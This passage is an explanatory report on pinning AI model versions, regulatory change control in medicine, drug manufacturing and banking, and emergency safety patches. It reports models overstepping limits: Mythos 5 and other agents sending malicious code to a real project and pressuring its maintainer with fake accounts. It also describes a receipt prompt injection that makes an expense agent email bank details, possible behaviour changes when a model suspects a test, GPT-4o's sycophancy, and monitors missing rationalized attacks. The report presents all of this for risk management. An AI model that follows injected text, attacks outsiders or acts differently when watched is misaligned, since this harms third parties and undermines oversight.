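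But waiting doesn't necessarily make the new model behave more differently. When Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol, performance had reliably changed on 15% of the mathematics questions. In the two smaller steps, through GPT-5.5, it had changed on 23% and 24%, partly because performance on some questions improved and then worsened again. On the other two tests, the direct move changed more questions than either step alone but fewer than both together. Skipping a version can therefore be reasonable and saves a round of testing, provided the company starts the next upgrade well before the retirement date.

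## How medicine, drug manufacturing and banking control model changes

The expense company chooses its own tests for a new model, and nobody outside the company will object if it skips some. Companies that make heart monitors or vaccines have to satisfy a regulator, and banks answer to supervisors. The rules in these industries address changes to a system after it has been tested and approved, a problem much older than language models.

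### What validation proves

*Validation* means producing documented evidence that a specific version of a system does its intended job. The expense agent's job is to apply the company's travel policy to its staff's receipts. A high score on a public mathematics test wouldn't validate the agent, and neither would last year's tests of a different snapshot.

In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells manufacturers to work out, after any software change, how far it could affect the rest of the system and to retest accordingly. The FDA had traced 242 recalls of medical devices between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of them (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release.

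With ordinary software, a programmer can often show that a change to the printing code can't affect the dose calculation, so the dose calculation doesn't need retesting. Nobody can rule out effects this way for new weights, because training can alter a model's behavior anywhere. A new snapshot therefore needs the full set of tests, however minor the provider says the update is.

Two model versions can both pass validation and still treat the same people differently, because each only has to be good enough for the job. A regulated company deciding a long run of similar cases therefore still needs to pin the version, or use a bridging sample if it has to switch.

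### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

AI made changes to medical devices harder to control because a manufacturer can keep improving a model by retraining it on new data. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that it had typically authorized *locked* algorithms, which give the same result for the same input and don't change with use. A manufacturer that wanted to improve one significantly might have to apply again. An algorithm that kept learning from patients might improve, but it would no longer be the version the FDA had reviewed.

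A *predetermined change control plan* avoids both problems. The manufacturer describes future changes and the tests they must pass in its application, and the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device. Congress wrote this into law at the end of 2022. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024. It reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). The guidance consists of recommendations, but a manufacturer must get its plan authorized before using it.

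Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, names the three parts. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumors on lung scans from two brands of scanner. Its plan might contain the following:

1. *The described modifications.* The company will retrain the model so that it also works with a third brand of scanner. The FDA wants specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve accuracy" would be too vague.
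2. *The modification protocol.* The company explains how it will collect scans, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The retrained model must find at least 92% of the tumors in 500 scans it hasn't seen, and do no worse than before on the first two brands.
3. *The impact assessment.* The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests control the risks. One risk here is that learning the third brand makes the model worse at the first two.

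If the retrained model passes, the company can release it without a new application, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The company can't use the plan to release a model that misses a limit or to make other significant changes. For example, having the software diagnose cancer instead of marking suspicious spots would change the device's intended use, so the company would have to go back to the FDA.

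An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe. Its maker, Caption Health, submitted a plan for future modifications, which the FDA highlighted in its 2021 action plan for AI software.

Under such a plan, the FDA reviews the test in advance instead of reviewing each model version. This saves time but makes the choice of test very important. If the 500 lung scans all come from big-city hospitals, successive updates could pass while making the model worse for patients elsewhere.

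### Drug manufacturing: static models and identical outputs

European drug factories follow *good manufacturing practice* (GMP), a set of rules meant to keep every batch of a medicine up to standard. Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guide covers computerized systems. The current version, from 2011, allows changes to them only through a defined procedure and calls for formal agreements with outside suppliers.

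On July 7, 2025, the European Commission published drafts of a revised Annex 11, a revised chapter on documentation, and a new Annex 22 on AI (*Stakeholders consultation EudraLex Volume 4*). The revised Annex 11 would be much more detailed, growing from five pages to 19, according to Maruccia in *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*. Under that draft, the drug maker remains fully responsible for a system even when an outside service runs it.

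The draft Annex 22 concerns *critical* uses of AI, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. A camera system that rejects cracked vials would be one. In such uses, the drafters would allow only models that meet three conditions:

| Condition | Vial camera with a fixed model | Pinned language model from a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Static: the model doesn't learn during use | Yes | Yes |
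| Deterministic: identical inputs give identical outputs | Yes, if the software is built for it | Usually not |
| Not generative AI or a large language model | Yes | No |

Pinning a model makes it static but not deterministic. A factory that ran its own language model with batch-invariant code could probably make it deterministic too, and so meet the second condition. It would still fail the third, so that condition is stricter than a concern about varying outputs would justify.

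Even a model that always gives the same output for the same input may not apply a consistent standard, because two photographs of the same cracked vial are never quite identical. The draft's other requirements address consistency more directly. The factory must test the model on independent data against limits set beforehand, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces.

After testing, the factory must put the model, its software and the whole process under change control. It must consider whether any change to these, including a change to the objects the model examines, requires a retest. If the factory switches to vials of darker glass, for example, it has to retest the camera model or justify not doing so. It also needs a way to detect unauthorized changes.

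The draft would allow generative AI outside critical uses if a qualified person takes responsibility for its output. A language model could write training materials for factory staff, but it couldn't decide whether a batch of vaccine is fit for sale.

Many respondents objected to the third condition, arguing that the rules should consider the intended use and its risks instead of categorically banning particular technologies such as language models, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026). IFPMA (2026), a trade body for drug companies, also notes that the draft leaves out dynamic, probabilistic and generative AI. The objection is reasonable where a person or a second instrument checks every result, since a varying answer then does little harm, but it is weaker where the model's answer is final.

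The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors helped write the draft, is reconsidering the ban. According to its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026), the agency invited experts to present evidence on June 30 and held a closed session for the drafting group the next day. The first topic in its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was how regulators might allow adaptive and probabilistic models.

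No final text had replaced the draft by August, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026). EMA's inspectors planned to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, but Scilife, a software vendor, notes that this is only a target and that no effective date has been set. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until a revised one takes effect. A drug company planning for 2027 can't safely assume that the final text will either keep or drop the ban.

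In its *Computer Software Assurance* guidance, finalized in September 2025, the FDA asks medical device manufacturers to start by considering what would happen if the software in their factories failed. If a failure could foreseeably put patients at risk, the manufacturer writes detailed tests and keeps full records. If not, staff can explore the software without a script and write a short note of what they tried and found.

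This approach covers software that device makers use in production and quality control. It doesn't cover software inside a device or apply to drug factories, but the principle suits language models well. A new snapshot might need an hour of trying out in a tool that drafts training materials, but it would need a long, scripted test in a tool that approves finished pacemakers. The expense company could likewise spend most of its effort on approvals and payments and very little on the wording of reminders.

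### Banking: from SR 11-7 to a gap for generative AI

US banks use models for tasks such as pricing loans and spotting fraud. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve calls this guidance SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Under the version from the FDIC (2024), banks should validate models they buy from vendors just as they do their own. People with no stake in the result should do the validation, generally before the bank first uses the model. Banks should also review each model at least once a year and validate any material change.

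The 2011 guidance describes a test much like a shadow run. When a bank adjusts a model, it should compare the forecasts of the old and new versions with what later happened. If the new version doesn't do better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. Banks should also log all code changes and let only approved people make them.

The guidance, as RiskSpan quotes it, also said banks should have contingency plans for when "the vendor model is no longer available". It recommended keeping as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the vendor closed or either side ended the contract. A bank that rented a language model could have used this advice almost unchanged.

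*SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, published in February 2026 by GARP, an association of risk managers, treated it as settled that SR 11-7 covered advanced AI. In its view, the remaining question was whether the guidance's methods still worked for models whose behavior could change between validations. Two months later, the agencies removed generative AI from the guidance's scope.

The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), dated April 17, 2026. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but banks should still use their ordinary risk management to decide what controls such tools need. The guidance does cover ordinary statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

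For those models, banks should still validate vendor products and monitor their results, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. But the new guidance no longer includes a general call for a yearly review, and its section on vendors is much shorter. The older text gave detailed advice on choosing vendors and planning for the end of a contract, according to IBM's comparison of the two. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

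In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They had not yet done so in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA. In September, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

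On November 4, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework uses "super intelligence" for what the OCC called AI before a recent executive order. Under the framework, examiners should judge an agent mainly by what it could do wrong, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that can send payments may need tighter control than a very capable model that only drafts internal documents.

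The OCC's framework covers model changes in more detail than SR 26-2. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess the risks of each use after a material change and review its privacy controls when the model or provider changes. It may also adapt its validation to how quickly a model changes and how much the model depends on a vendor's updates. These are suggestions for examiners to consider. The framework doesn't create requirements for banks, and other agencies' examiners don't have to use it.

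### The proposal to suspend agents after a version change

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a much stricter rule for financial institutions. (This is Advaith Nila Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who examined the GPT-4 study.) The paper sorts agents into three tiers by their potential harm, autonomy and tools. When an agent's model version changes, the institution must immediately suspend the agent and revalidate it. The institution can't waive this requirement for the two higher tiers.

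The main reason for the rule is the way they monitor agents. They turn each record of an agent's reasoning into a list of numbers and average the approved examples into a vector **g**. They do the same for the agent's recent work, which gives a vector **p**, and measure the drift between them as

D = 1 − (**g** · **p**) / (|**g**| |**p**|).

D is zero when the two averages point in the same direction, and grows as they diverge. A new model may phrase its reasoning differently even when its decisions are just as good, so the old average no longer represents normal reasoning. The institution discards it and builds a new one. For the top tier, the new average requires at least 500 examples, and people have to review at least 50 of them.

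The evidence for the method comes from a simulation of 17 agents, which used artificial vectors and included no language model calls or version changes. When one agent failed its test, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. This shows that the calculations work as intended, but not that suspending real agents prevents bad decisions.

The method is also hard to apply in practice because it needs the agent's full reasoning, which providers now return only in encrypted form. A bank could monitor the visible messages and tool calls instead, but this would differ from the monitoring Narayanan and Nagaraj describe.

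Automatic suspension makes sense as a last resort for an agent on an alias, since a possible delay is better than letting an untested model approve loans. A bank that pins a snapshot can usually avoid the delay by validating the new version while the old one keeps working, and switching only after the new one passes. It then needs to suspend the agent only if the old snapshot becomes unavailable before the switch or changes unexpectedly. For the expense review, a two-week suspension would leave about 660 claims waiting, and the company would have to find people to decide them.

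### The EU AI Act: substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), the provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must complete a *conformity assessment* before selling or using it. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, records and human oversight. The provider is usually the company that sells the finished system, and a different company may have developed the model inside it.

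A *substantial modification* is a change made after the system has entered service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. It requires a new assessment. If another company makes the change, that company can become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

The Act's most explicit rules on planned changes cover systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determines them and their effect on performance in advance and includes them in the technical documentation. This is similar to the FDA's change plans, but for many high-risk systems the provider does the assessment itself and no authority approves the plan first.

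It is less clear whether a provider can plan to replace one language model with another. The general definition could cover any planned change, but "we will adopt next year's model if it passes our tests" may not be enough of a plan, because nobody can yet assess how next year's model will perform. A careful provider would describe the tests in detail and still expect to have to justify the switch.

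These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Systems in service before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that replaces the model in an old hiring tool in 2028 might therefore bring the tool under these duties for the first time.

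### A change plan for sorting medical referrals

Suppose a hospital's heart clinic receives 400 referral letters a week, about 40 of them urgent. A hosted language model marks each letter "urgent" or "routine", and doctors read the urgent ones first. The worst likely error is an urgent letter in the routine pile. The clinic could write a plan modeled on the FDA's three parts:

| Part | Contents |
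|---|---|
| Intended job | Put letters about adult patients in reading order. A doctor reads urgent letters the same day and all others within ten days. The model can't decline a referral. |
| Permitted changes | A newer pinned snapshot from the same provider; new wording in the prompt; new software for scanning letters |
| Changes outside the plan | Letters about children; a third category; any decision without a doctor; a move to an alias |
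| Main risks | The new version treats short letters as routine, or misses unusual symptoms in older patients. |
| Tests | Three runs on 1,000 past letters, of which doctors judged 300 urgent; then four weeks of shadow running on live letters |
| Limits for urgent letters | The new version misses at most 6 of the 300, and at most 3 that the old version caught. Among 100 urgent letters about patients over 75, it misses at most 3. |
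| Limit for routine letters | It marks at most 70 of the 700 as urgent. |
| Rollback | The old snapshot stays ready for eight weeks. The clinic returns to it the same day if doctors find four urgent letters in one week's routine pile, or if a misplaced letter harms a patient. |
| Approval and records | A named doctor approves the switch. The release record holds both versions, the test results and the date. |

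A letter counts as missed if the model marks it routine in any of the three runs, because a patient's letter normally goes through the model only once. The staff who adjust the prompt shouldn't see the 1,000 letters.

The limit of 6 in 300 allows a 2% error rate, but in a sample of this size the true rate could be around 4%, so a doctor still reads the whole routine pile within ten days. The limit on routine letters marked urgent is needed because a model could catch every urgent case by marking all the letters urgent, which would make the order useless.

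The threshold for rollback has to allow for chance. A version that misses 2% of urgent letters would misplace two or more of the 40 in about one week out of five, so a threshold of two would soon make the clinic roll back an acceptable version. The same version would reach a threshold of four in fewer than one week out of a hundred. If the miss rate rose to 10%, the clinic would reach that threshold in more than half of all weeks.

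After a rollback, doctors should immediately read every unread letter that the new version marked routine, because returning to the old snapshot protects future patients but doesn't correct letters that were already misclassified.

A company that sold this system as a medical device would submit a much more detailed version of the plan to the FDA. A clinic that uses an authorized product can't change the manufacturer's plan, but it can use its own plan to decide when to accept an update.

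### When the vendor controls the update

Most of these rules assume that the organization responsible for a model can decide when the model changes. A customer of a hosted language model can decide when to move to another snapshot, but the provider decides when to change the serving stack or retire the old snapshot.

| Rule or proposal | What works for a vendor's model | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
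| FDA change plan | Testing a new snapshot against agreed limits | Describing how the vendor will collect data and retrain |
| Draft Annex 22 | Change control over a self-hosted model | Critical uses of any language model |
| FDA software assurance | Light checks for low-risk uses | Retesting after a change that nobody has announced |
| SR 11-7 (replaced) | Validating by results; planning for the vendor's exit | Yearly reviews, if the model changes every few weeks |
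| SR 26-2 | Monitoring vendors' traditional models | Generative and agentic AI, which it excludes |
| OCC framework | Adapting checks to a vendor's updates | Requiring a bank to make those checks |
| *Recursive Governance* | Stopping an agent after a known version change | Reading encrypted reasoning |
| EU AI Act | Tests planned in the first assessment | Predicting how a future model will perform |

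The protocol is the part of the FDA's plans that is hardest to apply to a rented language model. A manufacturer that trains its own lung-scan model can explain where new images will come from and how it will retrain the model. If it rents a language model instead, it may learn almost nothing about the next snapshot's training data, though it can still commit to strict tests of the finished version. The FDA's willingness to accept that much uncertainty probably depends on the device's risks, so a system that sorts letters for a doctor to read would have a better chance than one that sets insulin doses.

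Undisclosed changes are a problem under every set of rules, because change control starts only when somebody knows about a change. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that institutions check the provider's API every hour for a new version of a top-tier agent's model. This would detect a new version identifier, but not a new safety classifier running under the same identifier, so the clinic would also need to rerun some of its test letters every week.

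A contract can help with both problems. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The agreement doesn't have to include a long notice period, so the provider has to negotiate one. For the clinic, useful terms would be a date before which the model won't be retired and advance warning of changes to filters or routing. A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and may do better to buy from a company that has it.

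Time is the hardest constraint. If the clinic spends two weeks on the stored letters, four on the shadow run and eight with the old version ready for rollback, the plan takes 98 days. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice of a retirement, which would leave only 18 days for rollback instead of 56. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice, which is enough, but the three months it gave for GPT-4o would have been six days too short. The clinic has to start testing a replacement before its provider announces a retirement, or be ready to have doctors sort the letters until a new version passes.

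## When a safety patch should override a pin

The heart clinic's change plan takes 98 days, and some faults need fixing sooner. A *safety patch* is a change that stops a model or its safeguards from causing a known harm. It may be a new snapshot or a new filter in front of the old one. Either way, a customer with a pinned task has to choose between keeping a known fault and accepting a change it hasn't tested.

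Suppose the expense company faces this choice on Monday, October 12, with 2,000 claims decided and 2,000 to go. A security researcher has just shown that faint gray text in a photographed receipt can take control of the company's pinned snapshot. An agent that reads such a receipt will email its notes file, which contains employees' bank details, to whatever address the text gives. The provider's newest snapshot ignores such text.

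### Two good arguments

A frozen model keeps its known faults. This trick will still work on November 20 and on every later day until the provider retires the snapshot, and by then many more people will know it. Any new ways people find to misuse the model will keep working too. The pin also helps an attacker, who can open his own account, practice on the same weights until his receipt succeeds nearly every time, and then submit it once. Equal treatment, the main reason for pinning the expense review, counts for little here because nobody benefits from having everyone's bank details exposed equally. The employees also never agreed to the pin.

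The argument for keeping the pin is that a new snapshot changes more than the fault it fixes. At the rates used earlier, it would change the results of about 140 of the remaining 2,000 claims, and probably none of the receipts for those claims contains hidden text. It may also have faults that nobody has found yet, whereas the accounts clerks know the old version's weaknesses and work around them. If the provider instead makes the fix under the existing name without announcing it, decisions made before and after the fix are no longer comparable, and the company doesn't know which are which. A company that accepted every release its provider called a safety update would get little benefit from pinning.

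### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known bad update supports both arguments. On April 24, 2025, the company began moving ChatGPT to a new version of GPT-4o, and it finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more detailed. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a *reward signal* based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the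 changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and seemed to like it, but measuring whether people like a model is a poor way to catch flattery. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI hadn't told its expert testers to look for it. Some of those testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

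By Sunday, OpenAI knew it had a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout to judge a long series of similar cases would have started and ended on the old version, with two different configurations in between. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

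This case supports pinning because it shows that a company can test an update in several ways and still make its model worse. It also supports patching, because a provider that controls everyone's version can repair a fault for everyone in about a day. If each user had been pinned to the bad version, many would probably have stayed on it for months.

OpenAI mentions only ChatGPT in both accounts, so it's unclear whether the update reached the API. Willison (2025) calls the model "the custom GPT-4o model used by ChatGPT", which suggests that it was separate from the dated snapshots, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. OpenAI offers those snapshots as fixed versions, so they shouldn't have changed. A company that had pinned one almost certainly received neither the faulty update nor the fix.

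### Grok's system prompt

The faults in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, were outside the weights. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and restored the earlier text. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter reviews, a 24-hour monitoring team and public copies of its prompts.

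Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to a different part of the code had brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. Pinning the model's weights would not have prevented this incident or the earlier one.

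xAI also used prompt changes to correct two faults in Grok 4 in mid-July, and it published the edits on GitHub, as Willison (2025) recorded. This is a good way to make such a patch because outsiders can see what changed and when, but it doesn't prove that nothing else changed. After xAI removed an earlier instruction that protected Musk and Donald Trump from criticism, The Decoder found that Grok's answers about them were still softer than before, and suspected that other controls were in place.

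### Newer versions are not always safer

A company that switches to a newer snapshot for safety assumes that the newer one behaves better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has compared several versions on this point. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). He refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

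AISI then replayed the situation in simulation, first with the original task and then with 100 new exercises. Each new exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, as the later stages of a long agent task often do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and what usually stopped them when they didn't:

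| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
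| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

This looks like a strong reason to move an agent that was pinned to Mythos 5. But a customer who went from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, or from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, would have got a model that attacked more often. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier.

The low rates for the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. These models wrote that they might be in a test of *alignment* (whether a model acts as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that suspects such a test generally doesn't attack. The newer models may therefore be better behaved or only better at recognizing tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell which. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's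 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more freely than it would in a real network, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

The percentages come from hacking exercises with safeguards off, so they don't carry over to an agent that reads hotel bills. But the exercises do show that neighboring versions can treat people outside the task very differently. The expense company should try the hidden-text attack on the new snapshot rather than rely on its release date.

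### Late fixes in software and pacemakers

Programmers have argued about the same choice for years. Most programs rely on *dependencies*, code that other people write and update. A project can pin each dependency to one version or let it update to the newest compatible one.

*On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) examines projects that use the 500 most popular libraries in Maven, a large collection of Java code. More than 60% of these projects had a pin that was already out of date when they were released. Upgrading to the latest compatible version would have reduced known security holes in 10% of cases and introduced new ones in 3%. The data are from May 2023, and the analysis was delayed about a year and a half to give people time to find holes in the newer versions too.

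By this count, an upgrade was about three times as likely to help as to hurt, but most upgrades did neither. This supports updating regularly, but only weakly supports interrupting a task for every release. In rare cases, though, delaying an update can do serious harm. Vikram and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which left a published fix uninstalled for more than two months and in 2017 lost sensitive data on over 140 million people.

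Floating versions are also risky, because a malicious update spreads as quickly as a fix. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates in npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Pinning a project's direct dependencies did not reduce its exposure to malicious updates, and could increase it in projects with 498 or more dependencies, including indirect ones. A project can't control which versions its direct dependencies require, and many of those still float. An agent with pinned weights is in a similar position if its toolkit and filters keep changing.

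Vikram and colleagues counted only software upgrades that were supposed to be compatible. Such an upgrade may fix one vulnerability and change nothing else, but no one sells a new model snapshot that differs from the old one only in ignoring hidden text. The study's figures are therefore better evidence for patching an agent's filters and libraries quickly than for replacing its model.

Medical devices are a closer match, because a bad patch can hurt someone directly. The FDA's 2016 guidance *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* lets manufacturers make most changes that only strengthen security without a new review. If a security hole creates an unacceptable risk to patients, the manufacturer should warn customers within 30 days and distribute a tested fix within 60. A law that took effect in 2023 requires manufacturers of connected devices to fix ordinary security holes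 on a regular schedule and critical ones as soon as possible, outside that schedule. These rules for urgent fixes exist alongside the slower change plans for improving a device.

Even an urgent patch doesn't have to go to everybody at once. In August 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because a nearby attacker could have reprogrammed them. Experience with earlier updates suggested that roughly 14 of the devices (about 0.003%) would stop working completely during the update. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors at the next regular visit, and some who depended heavily on their pacemakers could reasonably wait.

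### Patching around fixed weights

A company often doesn't have to choose between the old snapshot and a new one. It can keep the weights and change what surrounds them, which is what OpenAI did on that Sunday night before its rollback was ready. Here are the expense company's options, starting with those that disturb its decisions least:

| Patch | What it stops | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
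| The agent can email only company addresses | The leak by email, whatever the model attempts | A person has to write to hotels about missing invoices |
| A filter holds back images with faint text | Most attack receipts | Some honest receipts wait for a person |
| A new line in the system prompt tells the agent to ignore instructions in receipts | Some attacks | Could shift any borderline decision |
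| The provider tightens its own safety classifier | The attacks it recognizes | Unknown until the company tests it |
| The agent moves to a new snapshot | This attack, if the tests confirm it | About 7% of results change |

Permissions come first because they don't depend on the model's judgment. In the replay, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 received, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model still attacked in every run. When they also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25. The instruction helped a great deal, but nobody would accept a lock that opened for three burglars in 25. (The instruction was in a summary, and one in the system prompt might have worked better.)

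Faulty reasoning can also cause monitoring to fail. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated when the evidence didn't support this. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, a monitor the company used to review past runs would probably not have flagged the model's behavior, because the faulty reasoning made the attack look acceptable. Blocking an agent's access to outside email prevents it from sending any, even if it reasons that doing so is acceptable.

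Patching around the weights doesn't keep the agent's behavior fixed, though. A stricter filter changes what the agent refuses, and a provider's router may send suspicious requests to another model, so similar claims can get different results before and after the patch. If the new filter holds back 1% of genuine receipts, it will affect only about 20 of the remaining 2,000, but those may all be faded taxi receipts from one city, so the same few employees would wait every time.

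The company should therefore treat the patch as a small version change. It runs the 200 old claims from its noise measurement with and without the filter, looks at which ones differ, and adds an entry to the release record:

```
patch:     agent can email only company addresses
applied:   October 12, 2026, 2:20 p.m.
reason:    hidden text in receipts can trigger outside email
tested:    300 attack receipts, 200 old claims
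approved:  head of security
```

Providers should publish dated notices of their own safety patches too, so that customers can separate decisions made before a patch from those made after it. Providers have a reason to withhold details, because attackers can use a full description of a fix to exploit systems that don't have it yet. But a notice that gives the date, the affected models and the kind of request involved reveals very little.

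### An emergency procedure

The company should write its procedure before it needs one, since people who are deciding under pressure will tend to choose whatever keeps the review on schedule. For the expense agent, it could have seven steps:

1. *Pause.* Stop payments and outgoing messages at once, and let new claims queue. A two-day pause delays about 134 claims, which is a small price if the alarm is false.
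2. *Judge severity.* Within hours, find out how much harm one case could do, how easily a stranger could repeat the attack, whether anyone can undo the damage and whether it could reach people outside the company.
3. *Restrict tools.* Take away every permission that the attack needs, starting with outside email and access to bank details.
4. *Patch.* Choose the change that removes the danger while disturbing decisions least. Move to a new snapshot only if nothing smaller is enough.
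5. *Test briefly.* Try the attack in many variations, then run the 200 old claims to see what else has changed.
6. *Resume or restart.* Continue from the last clean point if the agent's notes are trustworthy. Otherwise, rebuild them from the original receipts.
7. *Review affected cases.* Search everything the agent did while the fault was open, and correct what went wrong.

AISI's response to the July incident shows how fast the first step can be. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI reports that the staff running the evaluation began checking within minutes. When they found the malicious code on a public project, they declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access.

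A brief test can rule out only a fairly common failure. If 50 attack receipts all fail against the patched agent, the true success rate could be as high as 6%, and if 300 fail, as high as 1%. The tests should cover varied wording, languages and image quality, because 300 copies of one receipt would count as little more than one test. Companies that have pinned the same snapshot could share attack receipts, though not their employees' claims, to broaden their tests. For software libraries, Vikram and colleagues found that running the tests of up to five other projects that use the same library covered 35% to 100% more of its code than one project's tests did.

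The sixth step needs care because switching models doesn't clean up the old one's notes. If the old version copied the hidden text into its file on Harbour Taxis, the new version will read it there as part of its own records. It may then follow the text, even if it would ignore the same text in a receipt. In this case, the task shouldn't simply move at a checkpoint with its full history.

For the last step, the relevant period starts with the first claim on August 31, not the researcher's announcement on October 12, because the pinned snapshot had the fault from the beginning and somebody else may have found it earlier. Two searches after the 2026 incidents show how much work this can involve. AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing almost four million messages, when iTnews reported on the incident. Anthropic began with roughly 141,000 transcripts from evaluations in which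 it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The expense company should likewise first list every email the agent sent outside the company, which takes no judgment, and then decide which ones look suspicious.

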